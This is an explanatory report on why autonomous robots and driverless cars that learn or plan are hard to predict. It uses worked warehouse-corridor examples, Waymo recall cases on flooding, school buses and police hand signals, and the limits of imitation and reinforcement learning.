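# Why autonomous systems that learn or plan are hard to predict: for their developers, their certifiers and those who share their space

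## What it means to predict an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that makes its own decisions and acts on them without a person supervising or controlling it. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) uses roughly this definition and adds that the boundary is not sharp, since a mobile robot may find its own path while a person at a remote console picks the destination. Driverless taxis, delivery drones and the robots that carry shelves around warehouses are all autonomous to varying degrees.

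Many autonomous systems choose their actions with a trained model or by searching over possible futures, so nobody wrote down what they will do in each situation. Their developers, their certifiers and everyone who shares a road or a floor with them still need some expectation of how they will behave.

How hard a machine is to predict depends on how it gets from what it senses to what it does, and on how much of that process an outsider can follow. Making decisions does not in itself make a machine hard to predict. A thermostat makes decisions, as Fisher and colleagues point out, but it is so simple that nobody gains anything by describing it in terms of goals and beliefs. In *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018), members of a working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional body for safety engineers, drop the distinction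 between autonomous and automatic as "not useful". They instead consider any system for which a convincing safety argument is currently hard to make. That approach seems right for prediction as well.

### Three controllers in one corridor

Picture a robot carrying a shelf along a warehouse corridor three metres wide. Six metres ahead a worker steps out of a side door and stops to read a label. The part of the robot that turns sensor readings into actions is its controller, and engineers could have built it in several ways. (The figures that follow are invented.)

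They could have written a fixed rule: stop if anything is within two metres ahead, and start again once the way has been clear for three seconds. Predicting what this robot will do requires knowing the rule and whether the worker will still be standing there when the robot is two metres away. Anyone who has read the manual can make that prediction, and so, probably, can anyone who has watched the robot for a morning. Most surprises come from the sensors, for instance when the scanner misses a low trolley.

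Or they could have built a planner, a controller that compares courses of action and carries out the one with the lowest computed penalty. Suppose it has three options (wait, pass on the left, pass on the right) and measures penalties in seconds. The penalty for waiting is 5, the robot's estimate of how long the worker will stay. The penalty for passing is 1 for slowing down, plus 10 for every metre by which the gap between robot and worker falls short of one metre. The robot is 0.8 metres wide and keeps 0.1 metres off the wall; the worker is half a metre wide. With the worker's centre 1.20 metres from the left wall, the gap on the right is 0.65 metres, so the penalty for passing there is 1 + 10 × 0.35 = 4.5 and the robot drives past. If the worker is ten centimetres further out, at 1.30 metres, the gap shrinks to 0.55 metres, the penalty rises to 5.5, and the robot waits. If the robot then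 expects the worker to stay at 1.30 metres for ten seconds instead of five, perhaps because he has crouched down, it drives past.

Nobody wrote a rule about ten centimetres or crouching. Predicting the planner's choice requires the list of options, the weights in the cost function, the robot's estimate of where the worker is standing and its forecast of how long he will stay, and the worker has none of these.

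The engineers' remaining choice is a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from written rules. Suppose they trained a neural network on recordings of people steering carts through warehouses, so that it takes in a camera picture and outputs wheel speeds. It will probably slow down and drift to the right, because the people in the recordings mostly did. That tendency is encoded in millions of numerical weights, not in any line of the program. The engineers can predict the action by running the network on the picture, but the picture does not exist until the worker is standing there. They can also predict it from similar encounters, but this assumes that the new encounter is similar in the respects that affect the network's output, which may not be true if the worker is wearing a reflective coat and is half hidden by the door.

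Seeing the whole situation does not always make a system easier to predict. Spectators of the Go-playing program AlphaGo had the full position and all the rules in front of them, yet Winfield (2017), in *Part 1* of his blog posts on autonomous systems and safety, called its moves "beautiful but puzzling" and blamed the opacity of neural networks.

Learned limits are already starting to replace written ones in more ordinary machines. Smith (2022), in *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability*, gives the example of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream. A conventional pump stays within pre-set dose limits, while some newer pumps judge whether a requested dose is dangerous. A machine-learning version bases that judgement on patterns in earlier dosages, so the limit can shift from case to case, and a nurse can't look it up on a chart as they could a pre-set one.

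Robots often combine a trained network that recognises people, a planner that picks the path and a fixed, lower-level emergency stop. The same robot can therefore be easy to predict in one respect and practically impossible to predict in another.

### Predictable to whom, and about what

In this report, predictability means how well a specified observer, with specified information, can say beforehand what a system will do. Any assessment of it must also specify how far ahead the observer is predicting and in how much detail.

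The warehouse manager's logs record many thousands of meetings between robots and workers, and in 2% of them the robot passed within half a metre of the worker. If next month brings 10,000 meetings, independent of one another and under the same conditions, she can expect about 200 close passes and be fairly sure that the number will fall between 170 and 230. For any single meeting, her best guess is that the robot will keep its distance. That guess is right 98% of the time, but it misses every close pass, when a warning would have been useful. An engineer with a copy of the controller and the worker's exact position can compute the robot's next action, but he cannot give a monthly rate of close passes unless he also knows where workers tend to stand.

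Either forecast holds only under certain conditions. Engineers call the stated conditions in which they intend a system to work, such as roads, weather, speeds and times, its operational design domain (ODD). For the robot these might be dry floors, lit corridors, walking pace and trained staff, so the manager's 2% does not apply on a night when the sprinklers have wet the floor. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) attributes much of the difficulty to the environment, contrasting small automated systems in predictable environments with large autonomous ones whose surroundings change in ways nobody can predict. A warehouse operator can make a robot's surroundings somewhat more predictable by locking a door, but a city mostly can't restrict access this way.

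A deterministic system can still be hard to predict. A program is deterministic if the same input and starting state always give the same output. One such program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111, and the numbers climb to 9,232 on the way. Nobody knows a formula that gives the number of steps without working through them. A trained network is also deterministic once engineers have frozen its weights, a point Flaherty makes in *AI certification* about AI models in uncrewed vehicles. The running example in the working-group paper by Alexander and colleagues is a network of this kind, which reads medical scans and always returns the same diagnosis for the same image. The paper still lists problems in assuring the network's safety that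 nobody clearly knows how to solve.

The physical machine is less deterministic than its program. According to *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018), engineers cannot precisely estimate the running time of even simple instructions, because of how modern processors store data and start work that may not be needed. If a computation starts thirty milliseconds late, the robot may use a later camera image. A worker crossing the corridor will have moved about four centimetres in that time, which can be enough to make the planner choose waiting over passing.

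Randomness does not rule out prediction. Suppose two robots meet head-on and each waits a random time between zero and four seconds, so that they don't both set off at once. Nobody can predict the next wait, but the average of a thousand waits will almost certainly be between 1.9 and 2.1 seconds.

Reliability is also distinct from predictability. Fisher and colleagues call a software system reliable to the extent that it meets its requirements consistently. If a robot is required to touch nobody and to arrive within four minutes, it can do both on every trip while passing people sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, so the worker with the label can't tell which side it will take. A robot can also be predictable without being reliable, for example if it jams on the same ramp every afternoon.

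The European Union Aviation Safety Agency defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI application produces its results (quoted in Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). The planner in the corridor could meet this definition very well. Its log would list a cost of 5.0 for waiting, 5.5 for passing on the right and 9.5 for passing on the left. A worker who read the log afterwards would have the complete reason why the robot stopped, but he still could not have expected it to stop, because he did not know that he was standing five centimetres past the tipping point.

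Fisher and colleagues describe two cars that break the speed limit, one because its software is wrong about the limit and the other because speeding appears to be the only way to avoid a crash. An investigator with the records can tell the two cases apart, and may need to, but a driver in the next lane sees only a fast car. Conversely, someone who has watched the robot make five hundred passes through the corridor may forecast the next one quite well without knowing why it moves as it does.

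### "Neither random nor unpredictable"

Some engineers reject the claim that these systems are hard to predict. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a trained model's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable", because they are statistically consistent with the training data and similar inputs get consistent responses. They are referring mainly to what the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls "learned" AI, models that no longer change in service, as opposed to "learning" AI, which keeps adapting.

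The three engineers are right about randomness. They are also right about predictability when the question is the manager's kind, about a rate over many cases, and the person asking has plenty of test data from the conditions in which the system will operate. Their claim is much less useful for predicting a single action in an unusual case. Their own paper lists detecting unintended behaviour in edge cases, and performing acceptably on data unlike the training data, among the open difficulties. *System Design in the Era of IoT* describes uncertainty as the difference between a system's average and its extreme behaviour, and in those terms the engineers' claim covers the average.

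The phrase "similar inputs" is also misleading, because two pictures may look alike to a person and still get different responses from a network. Researchers have repeatedly found small, carefully chosen changes to an input that lead a network to a wrong output, and the working-group paper by Alexander and colleagues lists this among the known errors of the technique.

How much this matters depends on the use. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The developers deliberately chose a function of low criticality, and a pilot can decline a poor recommendation, so a good rate is most of what anyone needs. A good rate is less useful to the worker in the corridor, who has no recommendation to decline.

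### Three observers

Each person who has to predict the same robot therefore faces a different problem, so it helps to organize the subject by who is making the prediction.

A developer has the code, the weights and the logs, and can rerun any past encounter as often as she likes. But she also needs to know what the system will do in situations she has not thought of, and what she should write down about them now. *Autonomics* (2019) states that next-generation autonomous systems will have to operate under conditions that are unpredictable when they are developed.

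Certification is the judgement by an authority or an independent assessor that a system may operate. The certification analyst weighs the evidence for it, working from what the developer hands over. He has to predict how often the system will do harm over its whole life, across all the trips its ODD allows, and judge how far he can trust that number. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes part of the task as predicting performance in contexts that the system has not yet encountered. Fisher and colleagues observe that existing methods often assume that the possible hazards are finite, that analysts can identify them all beforehand, and that the list will not change while the system is in use. These assumptions are already hard to defend on an open street, and harder if the controller keeps learning. Aviation's software standards add another difficulty because they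 expect explicit requirements, which a trained model does not have. Nor can analysts easily wait for operating experience to supply the missing evidence. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) calls this a chicken-or-egg dilemma, because a system needs proper assurance before it can be deployed at scale, but that assurance stays incomplete until it has been.

A peer is any person or machine that shares the system's space and must act on an expectation of what it will do. Examples include the worker with the label, a cyclist beside a driverless taxi and a second robot coming the other way. Peers need to predict whether the system will stop in the next two or three seconds and, if not, which side it will take. They have almost nothing to go on except the machine's shape, its movement and their memories of earlier meetings. Designers can help by choosing movements that reveal the goal early, which roboticists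 call legible motion.

Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2009), in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, saw that this need can restrict a machine more than is necessary for it to do its task and avoid direct accidents. A car on an empty road can safely keep to either side or the middle, but the British Highway Code puts every car on the left so that traffic can pass in both directions. Such limits reduce performance, and the three engineers accept this, warning that an autonomous system can be "too clever and flexible to be safe". In the corridor, the loss can be calculated on the planner's own scale. A robot that always waited would lose half a second with the worker at 1.20 metres, and four seconds with him flat against the left wall, where the planner would have driven straight past.

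## What developers cannot specify in advance

Before engineers build something safety-critical, they normally write down what it must do so that they can test it later. In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis give the simple example of an electrical switch that must close when the temperature reaches 80 degrees. Any competent engineer can build that switch, and an inspector can check it with a thermometer. They then ask what an employer should write down when a robot replaces a cleaner. The requirements could describe actions (where to sweep), objects (which kinds of dirt to remove) or results (what the floor should look like afterwards). In each case, someone still has to decide whether the robot may unplug a lamp that is in its way.

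The specification gap is the difference between the behaviour people want and the behaviour described in the written requirements. Every product has one, but many researchers think it is unusually wide for autonomous systems and that developers cannot close it. They argue that these systems work in an open environment, so developers cannot foresee every situation. A requirement must either list situations or state a general rule, and only a general rule can cover a situation nobody foresaw. But general rules rely on words such as "safe" and "reasonable", which have no agreed meaning that a machine could apply. They conclude that some of what people want will stay unwritten.

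Engineers have answers to each of these steps, and some work quite well. Much of the best evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. US manufacturers must describe safety defects and their remedies to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and these recall filings are unusually specific about what went wrong.

### An environment nobody can list

In the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020), Simon Burton, then a safety director at the car supplier Bosch, describes automated driving as "open context". He means that nobody can fully specify the environment at design time, because it is too complex and unpredictable or because it keeps changing. Developers therefore cannot know whether they understand the environment well enough to have identified every critical situation.

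*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives five reasons why developers will always miss something. People will invent new objects after the system is in use. Developers leave out unlikely events to save time and money, trusting that a helpful person will be nearby. Successful products end up in places their developers never considered. The variables in a rich environment combine in more ways than any tool can analyse. And attackers look for situations that nobody prepared for.

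Developers sometimes foresee an unlikely event but choose to leave it out to save money. The number of possible situations is a harder problem. Thirty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, dusk, a cyclist or a parked van, can combine in over a billion ways, and forty in over a trillion. Most of these combinations are harmless, but developers can't tell which ones matter without examining them in some way.

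Developers cannot specify in advance every situation that even a modest machine will face. Harel, Marron and Sifakis imagine a robot that parks cars for customers. It might have to notice a child left on the back seat or a pet asleep under the next car, or respond to an owner who runs after it shouting.

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that much of this difficulty would remain without machine learning. In their hypothetical example, an automated car drives past a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The developers have correctly specified the goal of preventing collisions with vulnerable road users, but their description of the environment omits hidden areas that could contain a pedestrian. The car therefore keeps to its lane at a speed from which it cannot stop in time. The omission would cause the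 same failure whether the controller was written by hand or trained.

The repair is fairly straightforward. The developers add hidden areas to the description of the environment and require the car to respond to pedestrians who may be in them. If they use a trained model, they also require its training data to contain labelled hidden areas. But somebody must first think of hidden areas, which are at least a hazard familiar to drivers.

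### Shrinking the environment

Developers can also limit the system to an environment they understand. Burton recommends starting with a restricted set of scenarios that developers can implement with high confidence, and widening the operational design domain (ODD) as evidence comes in. This approach is probably the most effective reply to the open-environment argument, and every driverless-taxi company relies on it to some extent.

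Restricting the conditions in which a system may operate has drawbacks beyond the lost business. Every restriction adds a condition to check. A car that may drive only in good light has to measure the light continuously, and Burton warns that such additions bring complexity and new causes of failure. In cars that hand control back to a human driver, tighter limits also mean more handovers, which he considers inherently risky.

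Waymo's flooded-road recall shows the method's usefulness and its limits. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The water was too deep to cross. The software detected that it might be, but the car only slowed down and kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described the defect as a risk that, on faster roads, its vehicles would slow but not stop for a flooded lane they had detected as potentially impassable. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

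The car failed to keep out of water that can make a vehicle lose control, a requirement everyone knew. It seems to have lacked a rule for stopping on a faster road when the water might be too deep. Such a rule isn't trivial to write, because most standing water is shallow enough to drive through, and a car that stops for every large puddle on a 40 mph road risks being hit from behind. Somebody has to choose the depth, or the degree of doubt, at which stopping becomes the better option.

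On the day of the incident, Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This was quick and sensible, but it relied on forecasting where water would be instead of deciding what a car should do when it reached water. A weather forecast would not predict flooding from a burst water main. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and the regulator asked for an amended report describing it.

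Developers could have foreseen flooding. In 2019, Harel, Marron and Sifakis had listed it, along with police instructions, among the conditions that are hard to predict and hard to specify even once predicted. The developers' difficulty here was specifying the details of a foreseeable situation. Relying on the open-environment argument alone tends to understate this difficulty.

### Catalogues and rare events

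Some engineers still try to list driving situations in advance. PEGASUS, a German research project, organised driving into a catalogue of scenarios described in layers, with standard vocabularies for things such as road types and weather. Each scenario includes limits that the car must respect, such as a minimum time to collision with the vehicle ahead. Burton thinks well of the approach but sees two problems. It covers only hazards from known properties of the environment, and developers must include enough detail to show what makes a situation dangerous without making the catalogue endless.

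A fleet that drives far enough should eventually meet the odd situations, and developers can then add them to the catalogue. The distance required depends on how rare those situations are.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation and that a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. Most drivers will never see any given kind, but a car will meet one of the 10,000 kinds about every 10,000 miles, which is roughly a year of ordinary driving for many people.

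Suppose each kind of encounter occurs on average once every 100 million miles, independently and at a constant rate. The chance that the fleet has not met a given kind after *m* miles is then e^(−m/100,000,000). After 10 million miles that is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, so the fleet can expect to have met only about 9.5% of the kinds. How often it meets a new kind depends on how many remain unseen.

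| Miles driven | Share of kinds met at least once | Average distance to the next new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9.5% | 11,000 miles |
| 100 million | 63% | 27,000 miles |
| 300 million | 95% | 201,000 miles |
| 500 million | 99.3% | 1.5 million miles |

Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In the invented world, a fleet with the same total and weekly mileage would meet about 200 unusual situations a week, about 70 of them of a kind it had never met.

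The calculation understates the developer's difficulty in some ways. It assumes that all the kinds are equally rare. If there were another 100,000 kinds that each turned up once in a billion miles, the fleet would meet less than a tenth of them in 100 million miles of driving. It would then still meet one it had not seen before about every 11,000 miles. The calculation also assumes that somebody notices each odd situation, recognises what was odd about it and writes a correct requirement after one example. Finally, it assumes that the miles come from the roads where the cars will later operate, with no distribution shift.

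In another way, the calculation greatly overstates the problem, because a new kind of situation often doesn't need a new requirement. A car that stops for any large object in its lane can deal with a sofa, a mattress or a fallen tree without a rule for each. Suppose such general caution handles 99 in every 100 new kinds of situation. After 100 million miles, the fleet would meet a new situation it could not handle once every 2.7 million miles, or about once every ten days at two million miles a week. That is too often if such situations tend to kill people, but perhaps tolerable if they mostly end with a car blocking a lane. Developers therefore cannot list every rare event in advance, but how much harm those events cause depends on the quality of the general rules.

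### What "safe" and "reasonable" leave open

Marron and colleagues believe that general rules can cover many unforeseen situations. In 2011, Japanese motorists who saw a tsunami coming up the road turned round and drove away, though presumably nobody had taught them to. The researchers propose building similar rules into machines, such as "when sensing danger, get away" and "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Separate definitions would specify which sensor readings count as danger or as not understood, and what slowing down means for a given machine. A vehicle on a highway might reduce speed, while a delivery vehicle on a factory floor might stop at once.

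Most of the difficulty is in those definitions. The Waymo car at the flooded road more or less followed the road-vehicle rule about slowing down, and it still entered the water. To keep it out, someone would have had to define slowing down as stopping for that road and that water.

The word "safe" has the same problem, though it seems more precise. Suppose a car driving past a row of parked vans needs half a second to react and can then brake at six metres per second squared. At 30 km/h it needs about ten metres to stop. To stop in time for a child who might step out five metres ahead, it can go no faster than about 19 km/h, and at two metres the limit is about 10 km/h. A car that could never hit anyone who stepped out would have to crawl past every parked vehicle in the city, which hardly anyone wants. The developer therefore has to decide how close and how likely a child must be before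 the car slows down, because the word "safe" doesn't specify those numbers. Formal safe-distance rules can express such assumptions as equations, but somebody must still choose the values.

Human drivers manage with words like "reasonable" partly because a court can work out afterwards what those words meant. Harel, Marron and Sifakis point out that courts often debate at length whether one person's decision in one situation was negligent. A developer needs that judgement in advance, for every situation the system might meet. The three also make the stronger claim that it is often nearly impossible to state, even in ordinary language, what a system should do in a single given situation. For example, if a safety problem puts a factory vehicle's critical and expensive delivery at risk, they doubt that the people responsible could have prescribed the right choice beforehand.

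If they are right, better programming languages will not close the gap, because the people who must write the requirement have not decided what they want. The claim seems right for such dilemmas but too strong for most driving. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, on what a car should do at a stopped school bus.

### Traffic law as the specification

Developers can use traffic law to specify some of a car's behaviour, since it is public and binding and people already drive by it. Nolte and colleagues treat laws as one of the sources from which developers should derive a car's required behaviour, and they point to work on structuring legal requirements so that engineers can trace them through the design. Traffic law is a weaker guide where rules interact or where a person with authority suspends them.

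In Texas, drivers who approach a school bus showing its stop signals must stop and remain stopped. Waymo had also designed its cars not to impede priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. For a long time, these two aims did not visibly conflict. According to Waymo's December 2025 recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. While a car was yielding to a stopped school bus, the new software sometimes calculated that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and of no collisions.

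The cars failed to meet a known requirement to remain stopped. Waymo says the remedied software no longer puts avoiding obstruction ahead of staying stopped for a school bus, which suggests that the missing requirement was an order of priority between remaining stopped and getting out of the way. Both features predated the fault, so a reviewer who read each requirement separately would probably have approved both. Developers can write priorities, but the number of pairs to rank grows quickly (50 goals make 1,225 pairs), and the right order within a pair may depend on the situation. Waymo also mentions cars wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards in its account of a later recall over freeway construction zones, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

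A different failure led to the same violation on 12 January 2026, two months after Waymo finished installing the remedy. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service staffed by people who give the car information or advice. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

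Here the law was clear, the car had at first complied with it, and the developers had designed the car to request human help when in doubt. Marron and colleagues recommend such requests, but note that designers must decide whom to contact, what skills that person needs and what information to send. The developers seem not to have specified what the car should do when the human's answer conflicts with its own sensor data. The car had stopped and asked specifically about active signals, so its software had presumably detected some sign of them. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined a probable cause.

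Police officers are a further problem for anyone who uses the law as a specification, because they can override the signs and lights that drivers must otherwise follow. On 8 May 2026 officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection when one of them signalled a Waymo car to stop. The car stopped at the line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian account of Waymo's recall filing 26E087. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer. With the officer out of view and the intersection apparently clear, the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which draws on the same filing. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, also says the car followed the officer's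 directions before something obstructed the officer. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo completed the software update on 6 November 2026.

A driver whom an officer has stopped must stay stopped until the officer waves her on. The car stopped but did not stay stopped. It apparently lacked a rule for how long a hand signal remains in force once the officer is out of sight. People rarely need this rule explained, but it is hard to write down. If the signal never expires, the car may keep waiting after the officer has left. If it expires after five seconds, the car will make the same mistake when a slow truck blocks its view of the officer for longer than that.

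In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Hogan also asks what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if an officer directs it onto a highway it is not allowed to use. He thinks driving is as much a social behaviour as a matter of rules, and expects companies to solve these problems one at a time as they come up. Developers can write an answer to each of these questions, so this part of the gap can be reduced, but nobody knows how many such questions there are.

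### Letting data stand in for requirements

If nobody can define a pedestrian, developers can use machine learning instead. They can collect a million pictures, have people mark the pedestrians, and train a network on this data, which takes the place of the definition. For recognising objects, this works far better than any written rule engineers have found, so the lack of a definition is a poor reason to give it up.

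The people who label the pictures still have to decide what counts as a pedestrian. They must decide, for example, whether to include a man in a wheelchair, a cyclist pushing her bike or a child on someone's shoulders. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, note that labellers work from their own idea of the concept. They cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. Web pages are probably harder to sort than pedestrians, so this figure should not be applied to street scenes, but it suggests that a label can reflect the labeller's mood as well as a stable definition.

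Recorded behaviour is a riskier substitute than labelled objects. In the Austin incident, five of the six vehicles that passed the stopped bus were ordinary passenger vehicles. A controller trained to copy the traffic on that street that morning would have learned to drive past school buses. The developer can remove such examples from the data, but she must then specify which behaviour is unacceptable, which means writing the requirement that the data was supposed to replace.

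Harel, Marron and Sifakis observe that when engineers train a component on good and bad examples of avoiding collisions, it is unclear how to specify what the component must do, either before they build it or when they test it. A tester can measure how often the component agrees with examples held back from training, but can't use that score to find out whether the examples represent what people want.

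Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude that fully specifying such components is impractical. They favour partial specification, in which developers write down the properties they are sure of and let the component learn the rest from data. A requirement might describe a pedestrian as a jointed wireframe figure, which covers most people in most postures, and checks during operation would help with the cases it leaves out. The researchers also report that a structured labelling tool made labellers more consistent. Partial specification seems the most sensible use of data, though they concede that it is hard to say how much is enough. Nolte and colleagues' requirement that training data contain labelled hidden areas is also partial. It ensures that the data include a known hazard without trying to describe every street corner.

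### Requirements that turn up in use

Developers discover many requirements by watching the machine. Harel, Marron and Sifakis give the example of a golf cart that repeats its path so precisely that it wears a track in the grass. Nobody would have thought to forbid this, because human drivers wander slightly without trying to. After seeing the track, developers can easily add a requirement to vary the path.

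Nolte and colleagues therefore regard monitoring in the field as part of the developer's job. When evidence shows that an assumption made during development was wrong and the risk is higher than expected, the company should reassess and update the system, and in severe cases ground the fleet until it has dealt with the problem. How well this works depends on how quickly the evidence arrives and whether the company finds the whole cause.

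Waymo's early steps on the school bus problem were fairly quick. Its monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September 2025. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October and installed the fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA had meanwhile opened an investigation after a media report of an incident in Atlanta, and inferred from Waymo's mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before. If Waymo's explanation is right, the mileage was weaker evidence of earlier incidents than it looked, because the cars had driven the first 100 million miles before the August software release that brought out the fault. A fleet's past mileage shows which situations it has met, but a software change can make an old situation difficult again.

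The violations continued after the missing requirement was written. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, lists 19 violations that schools had recorded in Austin and six in Atlanta.

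By then the situation was known and the desired behaviour was clear. Waymo could also have narrowed the ODD by not operating during school-bus hours. The Austin school district had asked it to do so, and Waymo refused, as Koopman, an engineer who writes on autonomous vehicle safety, recounts in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation, and school buses run much less in the summer.

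## How training produces behaviour that nobody wrote

A developer who cannot write down how a car should drive can still train a network to drive one. In imitation learning, she records people driving and fits the network to the recordings. In reinforcement learning, she lets the network try out actions, usually in a simulator, and scores the results. Many developers combine the two, starting from a copy of human driving and improving it by trial and error.

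With either method, the developer chooses the data or the score, the design of the network and when to stop training. The behaviour results from a calculation too long for anyone to follow, so she learns what the system does mostly by running it.

### Copying a driver

To train a network to steer a car along its lane, a developer records skilled drivers and stores each camera picture with the steering angle the driver chose. A training program feeds the pictures to the network, compares the network's angles with the drivers', and adjusts every weight slightly to shrink the difference. After millions of adjustments the average difference is small, and the developer puts the network in a car.

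The developer first loses track of the network's behaviour when she chooses its training data. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain hours of driving there and hardly any pictures taken with two wheels on the verge. Hiring good drivers therefore leaves the network with almost no training for the verge, though nobody decided that it should.

Fitting the network also hides some of its behaviour from the developer. Suppose that whenever the drivers braked behind another car, that car's brake lights were on and the gap was shrinking. A network that brakes for brake lights and one that brakes for shrinking gaps would fit these recordings equally well and get the same score from the developer, but they would act differently behind a car with broken lights.

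In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) found a shortcut of this kind. They trained vision-language models, which produce text from pictures and text, on about 50,000 samples of real driving. One version received camera pictures and a written description of the car's speed, recent path and route. Another received only the description. In a simulation with a three-second horizon, the first version scored 92.6 and the second 92.5. Both had apparently learned to continue whatever the car was already doing, which is usually right for three seconds of ordinary traffic. The other road users in the simulation did not react to the car, which may have made driving without pictures easier. Even so, a developer who looked only at the scores would not know that one version was driving without any view of the road.

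### Rewarding the outcome

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The network picks an action, the simulator computes what happens next, and a scoring rule turns the result into a reward or a penalty. The training program then adjusts the weights to make actions that lead to a higher long-run total reward more likely. Because training includes the situations that the network's own actions lead to, the network can learn what to do on the roadside verge.

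The developer now has to choose the score, and its consequences are easy to miss. Suppose the warehouse robot loses 0.1 points for every second it takes and 50 points for touching a worker. Waiting five seconds loses it half a point. Passing the worker instead loses it, on average, 50 points times the chance of contact, so training favours passing whenever that chance is below 1%. The developer has accepted a risk of up to 1% of hitting someone to save five seconds, probably without realising it.

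If she raises the penalty to 5,000 points, the threshold drops to one in 10,000, but the robot may then wait for almost anybody. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) describes the same dilemma. Over-protective rewards and penalties can remove much of the benefit of using reinforcement learning, while lenient ones can greatly increase the risk.

The robot also has to learn the chance of contact from its trials. If the true chance is one in a thousand per pass, there is about a 37% probability that a thousand practice passes include no contact. Training would then reward the time saved without any penalty for contact. If the simulated workers always stand still, the robot gets no practice with workers who step backwards.

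Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues note in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) that neither imitation learning nor reinforcement learning generally guarantees that the finished controller will behave as intended. They also say that checking the network alone is inadequate when the requirement concerns the whole machine, because the network's outputs affect its later inputs.

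### Small errors that build up

A steering network's commands change the next picture it receives on the road, but not when a developer tests it on recorded driving. On the road, an error of a few centimetres gives the network a view slightly unlike its training data, which makes another error more likely.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how bad this can get. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the copy differs from the expert with probability ε per step, measured in the situations the expert reaches. The copy's expected total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as εT². For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. If errors did not build up, the expected extra penalty would be only 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. Doubling the length of the task doubles this figure to 0.2 but quadruples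 the bound to 40.

The bound contains T squared because the copy can go wrong at any of T steps, and each error can spoil up to T steps. On a cliff road, for example, the first error sends the car over the edge, and every step from then on counts as a failure. Over 100 steps, the expected number of failed steps is about 4.9, roughly half the bound and nearly fifty times what it would be if errors did not build up.

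Most roads are more forgiving than this, and a car that drifts and then recovers incurs very little penalty. The bound also stops being informative quite soon. At ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000 it reaches 1,000, the maximum possible for the task. At five decisions a second, 1,000 decisions take 3 minutes and 20 seconds of driving. The result shows that a 99.9% match with recorded driving is compatible with almost any outcome on a journey of normal length, but it doesn't predict how often a particular car will leave the road.

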